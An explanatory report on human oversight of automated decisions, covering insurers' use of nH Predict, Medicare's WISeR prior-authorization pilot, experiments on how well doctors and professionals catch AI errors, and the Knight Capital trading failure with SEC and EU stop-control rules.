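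The best public evidence of nH Predict's effect on refusals is indirect. A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, as cited in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software, so the figure does not isolate the prediction's effect. There is also no public figure, comparable to Cigna's 1.2 seconds, for how long UnitedHealth's medical directors spent on each case, though the plaintiffs may learn this from the company's records.

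### Targets that make overriding costly

In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later tightened the target to 1%. The plaintiffs rely on similar allegations.

Suppose a coordinator has 30 patients, each with a predicted stay of 17 days, for a total of 510 days. If managers measure the target across the whole group, a 1% target allows about five extra days and a 3% target about 15. One patient who needed another week would make the coordinator exceed the 1% target, unless another patient went home earlier than predicted.

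A coordinator in this position can still disagree with the software, but each disagreement counts against their performance record. They may therefore follow a prediction even when they see that it is wrong. This differs from automation bias, and training or a better explanation of the prediction would not help much.

Such targets also make the evidence about the predictions' accuracy unreliable. If staff end payment close to the predicted date, actual stays will match the predictions whether or not patients were ready to leave.

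Insurers have a reasonable case for setting their staff some target, because a nursing home paid by the day has a motive to keep patients too long. But an insurer with a fixed income per member also has a motive to send them home early. It could avoid penalizing staff for justified overrides by scoring them on how often discharged patients return to hospital, or on whether independent clinicians agree with a sample of their decisions.

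### How much appeals correct

Appeals against insurers' refusals often succeed. Pain News Network's *Medicare Pilot Program Will Use AI* cites figures from the Center for Medicare Advocacy, a patients' group, on prior authorization, the requirement to get an insurer's approval before treatment. In 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of Medicare Advantage refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. ProPublica reported that the chair of a congressional committee put the appeal rate for Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans at about one in five refusals and the success rate at about 80%.

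The Lokken plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has an error rate above 90%, based on how many appealed refusals were reversed. The reversal rate on appeal is not the error rate for all refusals, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. By comparison, a government inspector's report in 2022 found that 13% of the refused Medicare Advantage requests it examined met Medicare's rules.

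On these figures, about 120 of every 1,000 refusals would go to appeal and just under 100 would be reversed, while the inspector's rate implies 130 mistakes. If every reversal corrected a mistake, appeals would fix about three quarters of the mistakes. But some appeals succeed because the doctor sends a missing document, which means the original refusal was correct on the evidence the insurer had. If that explains half of the reversals, appeals correct fewer than 50 of the 130 mistakes. The figures also come from different years and samples, so they cannot establish the exact share.

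Rogin reported on PBS News Hour that, outside Medicare, insurers selling plans on the government's insurance marketplace issued more than 49 million refusals in 2021, and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them. These federal data include refusals over paperwork that a doctor could fix by resubmitting the bill. Even so, if only 1% of the refusals were wrong and every appeal successfully challenged one of them, appeals would correct only about a fifth of the errors.

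A low appeal rate also weakens the insurer's incentive to review carefully. If only one patient in 500 appeals, the insurer almost always keeps the money that a wrong refusal saves.

### The fight over UnitedHealth's documents

The Lokken plaintiffs sued in November 2023. The judge held that federal law overrode several of their claims but let them argue breach of contract, because UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised decisions by "clinical services staff" and "physicians". The case therefore depends on who made the decisions, and most of the evidence about that is in UnitedHealth's files.

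In August 2025 UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases, and the court refused. UnitedHealth continued to resist wider requests, and on 9 March 2026 the magistrate judge ruled on seven categories of documents.

The plaintiffs won most of what bears on human control. UnitedHealth had to produce:

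- its policies and staff training for nursing home claims since 2017
- documents on how nH Predict works and whether it was meant to supplant doctors' decisions
- its internal AI Review Board's documents on the software
- performance, pay and disciplinary records for the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on care after hospital
- projected savings on that care from buying naviHealth

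UnitedHealth said that thousands of employees had taken part in ending coverage, so the judge told it to identify only those involved in the cases of 300 patients.

The judge let UnitedHealth withhold the software's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines because they were not relevant to whether the company had kept its promise that clinicians would decide. That seems right for a contract case, since source code would not show that a manager had pressed a coordinator to end a stay. But the lawsuit may therefore establish who made the decisions without anyone outside the company testing whether the predictions were accurate.

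A judge gave UnitedHealth until 29 April to hand over tens of thousands of documents (Hilton, 2026, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*). The company later received a further extension, which the plaintiffs did not oppose.

By then the two sides were also in dispute over the bids UnitedHealth had submitted to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. These bids set out an insurer's expected costs and the price of each plan. The plaintiffs had asked for them in March because they want to show that members overpaid for plans that promised review by clinicians. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026) says that UnitedHealth offered an incomplete set and began to insist that the plaintiffs first accept a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine. Roughly, this doctrine stops courts from awarding damages that would undo a price filed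 with a regulator.

On 1 September the magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to add the defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). Nearly three years after the suit began, the court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action or whether nH Predict had replaced anyone's judgement.

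### California's SB 1120

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, gives a regulator direct access to the kind of software that the Lokken plaintiffs could not fully examine. It covers health plans and insurers that use AI, an algorithm or other software, directly or through a contractor, to judge whether care is medically necessary.

The law's override requirement bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software must also use information about the individual patient, not only group data. Insurers can still automate approvals, which is sensible because a quick approval rarely harms the patient.

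The state regulator must be able to inspect the software for audits and compliance reviews. Insurers must also describe in their written policies how the software is used and overseen, and periodically review its performance.

Both requirements are necessary, because the regulator could not tell from a doctor's signature alone whether the doctor had considered the patient's history, and access to the software would not by itself help a patient whose circumstances the software had missed. Login records could prove that a doctor spent 1.2 seconds on a claim without opening the file, and so could hardly have considered what the law demands.

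A target like the one STAT described would be harder to detect. SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review and does not expressly ban bonuses or discipline tied to the software's output. An inspector who looked only at the software would miss such a target, because it is in personnel records. The law also doesn't specify whether "open to inspection" includes source code, training data or the ability to run test cases. In the Goyal experiments, such differences in access affected what an auditor could identify.

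Federal rules govern Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would not have protected the Lokken plaintiffs even if they had lived in California. The federal rules require an insurer to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and consider the individual patient's circumstances. A physician or other suitable professional must review any refusal on medical grounds. CMS guidance from February 2024 adds that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending coverage, and that the insurer must check the patient's current condition first. This guidance addresses the alleged misuse of nH Predict more precisely than SB 1120 does. CMS can audit insurers, but the federal rules have no clause like SB 1120's that opens the software itself to inspection.

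Among newer state laws, Maryland's HB 820 follows California's model closely. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to personally review each refusal made on grounds of medical necessity and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas's SB 815 prohibits software from making a refusal even "partly" and lets the insurance commissioner inspect its use at any time. The Texas wording is the strictest, but it raises the same problem as the credit cases. If a doctor refuses care after reading the software's recommendation, someone has to determine whether the software partly made the decision.

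### Medicare pays contractors for refusals

Arizona and Texas are also two of the six states in a federal pilot, Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), to which these state insurance laws do not apply. Traditional Medicare had rarely required approval before treatment, but since January 2026 the pilot has sent approval requests for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain, to private technology companies. A doctor can skip the request, but the company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

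Reducing wasteful care is a reasonable aim. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. It also reports that an earlier approval requirement for non-emergency ambulance journeys did not harm quality of care or access to it.

The payment method is more troubling. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a contractor earns a share of the average cost of each treatment it refuses, after a discount for refusals that Medicare would have made anyway. Courthouse News quotes a statement that the share can reach 20%. With a $1,000 treatment, a 3% discount and a 20% share, the contractor would earn $194 for a refusal and nothing for an approval.

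CMS requires a licensed clinician to confirm every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and discuss it with a clinician at the contractor. The contractor bears the cost of each new review but earns at most one payment, which it loses if an appeal overturns the refusal. CMS also audits decisions and reduces payments for poor accuracy or lateness.

Low quality scores cut payments by only 5–10%, according to CMS records described in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for the records and published about 1,000 pages of them. Suppose a contractor makes 1,000 justified refusals and 150 unjustified ones that nobody successfully challenges. Even with the full 10% cut, it earns as much as it would from 1,035 refusals at the full rate. CMS can also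 withhold payment altogether or end the contract, so the deterrent depends on how well its audits detect unjustified refusals and how readily it uses those powers.

The clinician who must confirm each refusal works for a company that profits from it. This incentive resembles the naviHealth targets, but the government created it, and it applies to the company rather than to individual staff.

### The pilot's first months

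CMS used its powers early, challenging four of the six contractors in letters sent from January to March 2026 (Hanson, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). In New Jersey, Genzeon had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the limit was three. Zyter had sent no decision letters in Arizona. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes, while Zyter blamed technical problems and a rushed start. CMS also questioned patterns of refusals at Virtix Health, the contractor in Washington state, and later required it to produce a corrective plan for missed deadlines. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) notes that this action did not concern the accuracy of Virtix's AI.

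According to EFF, two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. In Ohio, Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would approve all requests automatically until the software was ready. Doctors there still complained of patients in pain who waited weeks for an answer.

A Washington Post analysis cited by AASM, a sleep medicine association, found that contractors in Texas approved 62% of requests initially and 84% after human review. If both figures cover the same requests, reviewers approved about 58% of those that had not passed at first, so they were not just confirming the software's results. The comparable rate in Medicare Advantage is 92%, but a lower rate is not surprising here because CMS chose the WISeR procedures on suspicion of waste.

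The pilot's legal basis is also disputed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress as a rule because it "substantially affects the rights and obligations" of doctors and patients (Congressional Record (2026)). In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to overturn the pilot. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026.

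The first study of the pilot's effect on treatment compared health records from the six pilot states with records from the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The gap narrowed after the first three months. The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. CMS could learn more by having independent clinicians review a sample of refusals, but some of the drop may come from doctors who stopped proposing these treatments, which leaves no refusal to review or appeal.

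## Experiments on whether reviewers catch a machine's mistakes

California's SB 1120 relies on clinicians to catch mistakes by an insurer's software. Reviewers also overturn some correct decisions, so a useful experiment has to measure both these reversals and the mistakes reviewers catch. The balance between the two shifts with the system's error rate, as a hypothetical example can show.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

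Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and a reviewer catches 40% of those errors, leaving 30. If the reviewer also overturns 3% of the 950 correct decisions, that adds 28.5 new errors, for a total of 58.5, which is more than the 50 there would be without a reviewer. If the reviewer wrongly overturns only 1%, the total is 39.5.

| Cases | System's errors | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Errors left |
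| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000, reviewer wrongly overturns 3% | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| 1,000, reviewer wrongly overturns 1% | 50 | 20 | 9.5 | 39.5 |
| 1,000 from a more accurate system, reviewer wrongly overturns 1% | 10 | 4 | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| 100 contested cases, reviewer wrongly overturns 3% | 30 | 12 | 2.1 | 20.1 |

If the system makes only 10 errors, even the careful reviewer raises the total to 15.9. Review reduces errors only if the system's error rate is above *w* / (*w* + *c*), where *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches and *w* is the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly overturns. That threshold is about 7% for the weaker reviewer and 2.4% for the careful one.

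Contested cases are different because errors are concentrated there. With 30 errors in 100 cases, even the weaker reviewer cuts the total to 20.1. If those 100 cases are among the original 1,000, the other 900 contain the remaining 20 errors, so reviewing only the contested cases leaves 40.1 errors overall. Having the careful reviewer check all 1,000 would leave only slightly fewer errors and take ten times as much work.

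Contested cases are probably harder to judge, so a reviewer may do worse on them. But a reviewer who catches 40% of the errors in that group could still wrongly overturn up to 17% of the correct decisions in it without doing net harm. Finding the right cases to review is the bigger difficulty. Complaints reveal only some of them, and selecting cases with low confidence scores misses the errors the system makes with high confidence.

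The sums also count every error equally. A lender might reasonably accept a few more bad loans in exchange for fewer mistaken refusals.

### Recruiters and lenders

Researchers doubted human reviewers before current AI systems existed. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen studied the risk scores judges use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Gaube and colleagues cite this work as evidence that oversight can itself introduce errors and bias. They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI combinations by Vaccaro and colleagues as evidence that overseers can miss wrong outputs or fail to intervene effectively. Green's survey of oversight policies, published in a journal in 2022, found that lawmakers had mostly assumed human oversight would work.

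In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 professionals who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier either added up numbers against the clock, as a stand-in for work, or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had performed well.

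About a third of the participants had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also graded each characteristic, so participants could see plus signs next to "male".

The professionals followed the generic AI and the fair AI equally often. Those without AI favoured women, while those using the generic AI favoured men. The gender gap disappeared among those using the fair AI.

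The professionals did not follow either system very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software, rather than automation bias. The AI still influenced the professionals enough to reverse the direction of their gender bias.

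The way the experiment paid participants may partly explain the result. Nobody earned anything for being fair, and the generic system predicted performance better than the fair one on the researchers' data (92% accuracy against 85% for lending). Employers create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A warning that a system may discriminate does little to help reviewers who don't know whether their employer wants them to act on it.

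### Doctors given wrong advice

Experiments on doctors have found much stronger automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

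When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so a hospital could not count on either group to catch most of the errors.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports the same two effects in another simulated study, of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, while wrong advice made decisions less accurate than they were with no advice.

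These studies exaggerate the harm from an accurate tool, because they plant errors much more often than such a tool makes them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with a working system. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, or 2.3%. Pathologists did worse with AI than without it in 32 readings, and in 12 of those they had adopted a wrong answer from the system. They did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since in some of those cases they may have been wrong without AI too. Overall, pathologists did better with AI more often than they did worse.

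Doctors may also copy less in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics of a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which patients had used the chatbot and did little better than chance, which is some evidence against wholesale copying. But the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot or already agreed with it, and the comparison provides little evidence of what they would have done with a wrong assessment.

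### Doctors with AI against AI alone

A person reviewing a system's output can get better results than a person working without the system, but worse results than the system alone. Several trials have compared doctors working alone, doctors using AI, and the AI alone.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those who could consult the AI model GPT-4 as well as their usual resources had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The doctors gained little from GPT-4 even though the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it.

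Later trials found larger benefits. In a second trial by Goh and colleagues, on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or second opinion. Doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

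*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) gives enough detail to apply the arithmetic above. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answers of a system called CORA, with its cited sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

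CORA was clearly useful to the doctors, but the study's counts imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, so they would have done better still by accepting every answer. They caught 31 of its 92 errors (34%) and ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right (10%). Reviewers with those rates reduce errors only if the system is wrong more than about 24% of the time, and CORA was wrong 12.5% of the time.

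The study also partly tests reviewing only uncertain cases. Three doctors rated the citations on each of 192 questions. CORA was wrong on 13 of the 38 questions where most of the doctors found no citation that supported its answer, but on only 11 of the other 154. Checking those 38 questions, a fifth of the total, would therefore have covered just over half of the errors.

Even so, the doctors did worse than CORA on the doubtful answers. In 75 decisions, the doctor saw no supporting citation and only one of the two, the doctor or CORA, had been right at first. CORA was right in 50 of these, while the doctors' final answers were right in 40. Sending uncertain cases to a person helps only if that person is good at recognising the errors in them.

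### Systems that outperform their reviewers

In October 2026, *Science* published a comparison of physicians with MAI-DxO, a Microsoft diagnostic system that works through a case in steps, as a doctor would. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system coordinates a simulated panel of experts that decides what to ask and which tests to order, and updates its hypotheses as results arrive.

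EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

These physicians solved the cases themselves and did not review MAI-DxO's answers, so the study does not measure how many of the system's errors they would catch. The scores still suggest that overrides could make results worse. On the difficult cases, a doctor who replaced the system's diagnosis whenever it differed from their own would lower the success rate from 83% to 36%. To be useful, the doctor would have to recognise the 17 wrong diagnoses in every 100 while leaving almost all of the correct ones alone.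 However, checking a proposed diagnosis can be easier than finding it, particularly if a blood test can confirm it.

The comparison is limited because the cases were simulated and the physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital might assign a specialist team to a case this hard. But the advantage extends beyond journal puzzles. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an April study in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on actual cases from a Boston emergency department.

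Better accuracy on test cases does not determine who should be responsible for real patients. In the MAI-DxO benchmark, each case had a known diagnosis, and the findings came from a written record. A real patient may forget to mention a drug, refuse a test or get worse overnight. Somebody has to notice these problems, agree on treatment with the patient and answer for the result, and can do so without being better than the software at diagnosis.

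Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding forms of oversight. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person relies on the system's good outputs and corrects its bad ones well enough that the two together do better than either alone.

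The trials on doctors give little reason to expect a doctor and a system together to do better than either alone, and having doctors look for the system's errors gets harder to justify as systems improve. A human still needs to be able to take over as long as systems can fail or encounter cases unlike those they were tested on. Better systems therefore weaken the case for having a doctor redo every diagnosis, but not for having one who checks that the facts are right and can stop the system.

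### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent carries out a task in steps, such as finding a supplier, filling in an order and paying for it, and its operator may have to approve some of them. This is harder than reviewing one answer because a mistake in an early step can affect everything that follows. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that an agent's wrong judgement may carry over into its execution, evaluation and new planning. It also notes that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about.

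Repeated approval could easily become a habit. If one request in 200 is harmful, someone who clicks "yes" every time is right 99.5% of the time and saves much effort. Their record wouldn't alert a manager until the harmful request went through. The mammogram study gives some reason for concern, since its radiologists followed wrong suggestions after only 10 correct ones in a row. But it had no comparison group without those 10, so it doesn't show how much the run of correct suggestions contributed. Reading a scan is also quite different from approving a payment.

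The arithmetic is a reason to ask for fewer approvals. An operator could let the agent take steps that are easy to undo without approval, but require it for deleting files or for payments above a limit. Each request would then be more likely to deserve attention.

### Which measures improve review

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's output is popular because it gives them a view of their own to compare with it, but the evidence that it helps is modest. In the Everett trial, AI helped whether people answered before or after seeing its output. In the CORA study, all the doctors answered first, but in the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong, they still gave up their correct answer 17 times. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so the rate might have been higher if the doctors had seen it before answering. Recording first answers also lets an employer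 or inspector see how often reviewers change their minds, and in which direction.

There is little evidence that explaining an AI's recommendations helps reviewers catch its mistakes. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the recruiters and lenders could see that the generic AI was grading applicants by gender, but they followed it as often as the fair one.

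Citations can help doctors correct their mistakes, but they can also lead doctors to abandon correct answers. When CORA was right and the doctor had been wrong, doctors switched to the right answer in 77% of cases if they thought a citation supported it, and in 34% if they did not. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases without apparent support for CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 with it. These last two samples are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Still, it is understandable that a reviewer might stop checking after finding a source that seems to agree with the machine.

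General training is not enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. Its advice contained deliberate errors for one group and none for the other. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% consulted it, and that the group with flawed advice scored significantly lower. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial does not show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse.

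*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions work suggesting that AI helps more when doctors have had such training. That is compatible with the Pakistani result, because a course could help people use good advice better without teaching them to spot bad advice. Expertise in the task itself seems to offer more protection against bad advice. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced.

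*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues that found "cognitive forcing" strategies, which prompt doctors to pause and consider alternatives, ineffective against diagnostic bias. The trial concerned doctors' reasoning in general, not their review of AI output.

More time should help, at least where reviewers have almost none. Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal, which is too short to check a medical file. The evidence that extra minutes improve review is weaker. In the second Goh trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher and took longer, so the trial can't separate the effect of the extra time from that of the tool. How easily people can check an answer may matter as much as time, since they defer to the machine more when its output is hard to verify. In grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants preferred to focus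 on borderline answers, or on the kinds of mistakes they expected from the AI, rather than check everything. The workshops did not measure whether this caught more errors.

Seeded errors are wrong outputs deliberately planted among real ones. The mammogram and Pakistani trials used them for measurement, and an employer could do the same to estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch. It would need to plant quite a few, because a reviewer who catches 8 of 20 could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 64%. The employer should also include decisions known to be correct, or it will reward reviewers who reject everything. Employers might also plant errors to keep reviewers alert, but neither trial tested whether this works.

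The value of a second reviewer depends on who wins when the two disagree. Take two people who each catch 40% of errors and wrongly overturn 3% of correct decisions, and assume that they judge independently. With 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, the possible rules give very different results:

| Rule | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
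| Either of two can overturn | 32 | 56.1 | 74.1 |
| Both must agree to overturn | 8 | 0.9 | 42.9 |

Requiring both reviewers to agree before overturning a decision gives the lowest total but misses 42 of the system's 50 errors. Letting either reviewer overturn it catches the most errors but also reverses many more correct decisions. That can be worthwhile if acting on a false result is much worse than missing a true one. The EU's AI Act takes this approach for some uses of biometric identification, requiring two people to confirm a match. In practice, the second reviewer will probably add less than these figures suggest, unless they have different information from the first, such as the driver's own account in the Uber cases.

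## Automated trading: stop controls and the dispute over source code

Nobody can review an automated trading system's orders one by one, because it may complete more than a thousand trades in a second. People can only set limits in advance, watch the totals and stop the system if something goes wrong. All three safeguards failed at Knight Capital, a large US broker, on 1 August 2012. Its software made 4 million unwanted trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

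### How Knight lost control

The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

A Knight program called SMARS received customers' orders, known as parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders that it sent to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

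In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one, where the flag would still start Power Peg. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

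The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth sent child orders continuously because it received no signal that the parent orders were complete. Another part of Knight's software registered that they were complete but did not pass the information to SMARS. From 212 parent orders, SMARS bought and sold more than 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the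 trading.

### Why the people on duty could not stop it

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight noticed a large position building up in an account used partly for trades the software could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. The firm's monitoring tool did not raise alerts or display the limits, so the person watching had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell which system was causing the buildup.

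Knight left its technology team to find the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so new parent orders now triggered it there too.

Someone at Knight could presumably have disconnected SMARS within minutes, but the staff did not know which system to stop. In the terms Sterz and colleagues use for human oversight, they probably had causal power but lacked epistemic access. They also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Such guidance mattered because the router handled about 1% of all trading in listed US shares, and shutting it down over a minor fault would have left customers' orders unfilled.

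Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions over 45 minutes. If they had grown evenly, they would have increased by almost $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic block at the account's $2 million limit would have acted in under a second. A person who took five minutes to stop SMARS would have left Knight with about $740 million in unwanted positions, far less than the actual total but about 370 times the limit.

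### Limits before an order leaves

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC had adopted the market access rule, 15c3-5, in 2010, and most of it had applied since July 2011. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the rule covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers use their connection.

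The rule requires controls that act before an order reaches the market. They must block orders that would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, and catch apparent duplicates and orders with an abnormal price or size. The broker must describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

Knight had most of the paperwork. Before the rule took effect, its compliance staff listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. The chief executive later certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, without noticing that this was weaker than certifying that the controls did comply.

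One trading group at Knight had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies, so the firm knew how to build one. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed the system involved without considering whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013), less than 3% of what the failure had cost the firm.

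### The EU's stop controls

The EU's rules are more detailed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, sets out how investment firms must test, limit, monitor and stop their trading algorithms. It did not exist in 2012 and would not have covered Knight's US business, but comparing it with Knight's case shows what each requirement is for.

| Stage | What RTS 6 requires | What happened at Knight |
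| --- | --- | --- |
| Before a change | Testing away from the live market, and a review by a designated person | Nobody retested Power Peg after 2005 or checked the installation |
| Before each order | Automatic limits on price, value, volume and number of messages | The price limit did not apply to the 212 orders, and the account's limit could not block any |
| After repeated trades | An automatic shutdown after a set number, until a designated employee restarts the system | SMARS kept trading |
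| During trading | Monitoring by the trader and by independent risk staff, with alerts within five seconds | The monitoring tool raised no alerts and lagged |
| In an emergency | The ability to cancel all unexecuted orders at once, and arrangements for shutting a system down | Staff had no procedure for disconnecting SMARS |

The ability to cancel orders is called kill functionality. ESMA (2017), the EU's financial markets regulator, explained that a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its outstanding orders on every trading venue immediately. The firm does not have to build a single button that covers all its systems.

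Cancelling outstanding orders would not have been enough at Knight, because so many of its orders turned into trades that nobody could cancel, and SMARS kept sending more. The firm also had to stop the program producing the orders. RTS 6 separately requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

At Knight's average rate, the software would have completed about 7,400 trades before even the five-second alert appeared, and someone would then have had to read it and act. A system this fast therefore needs limits that take effect without human action.

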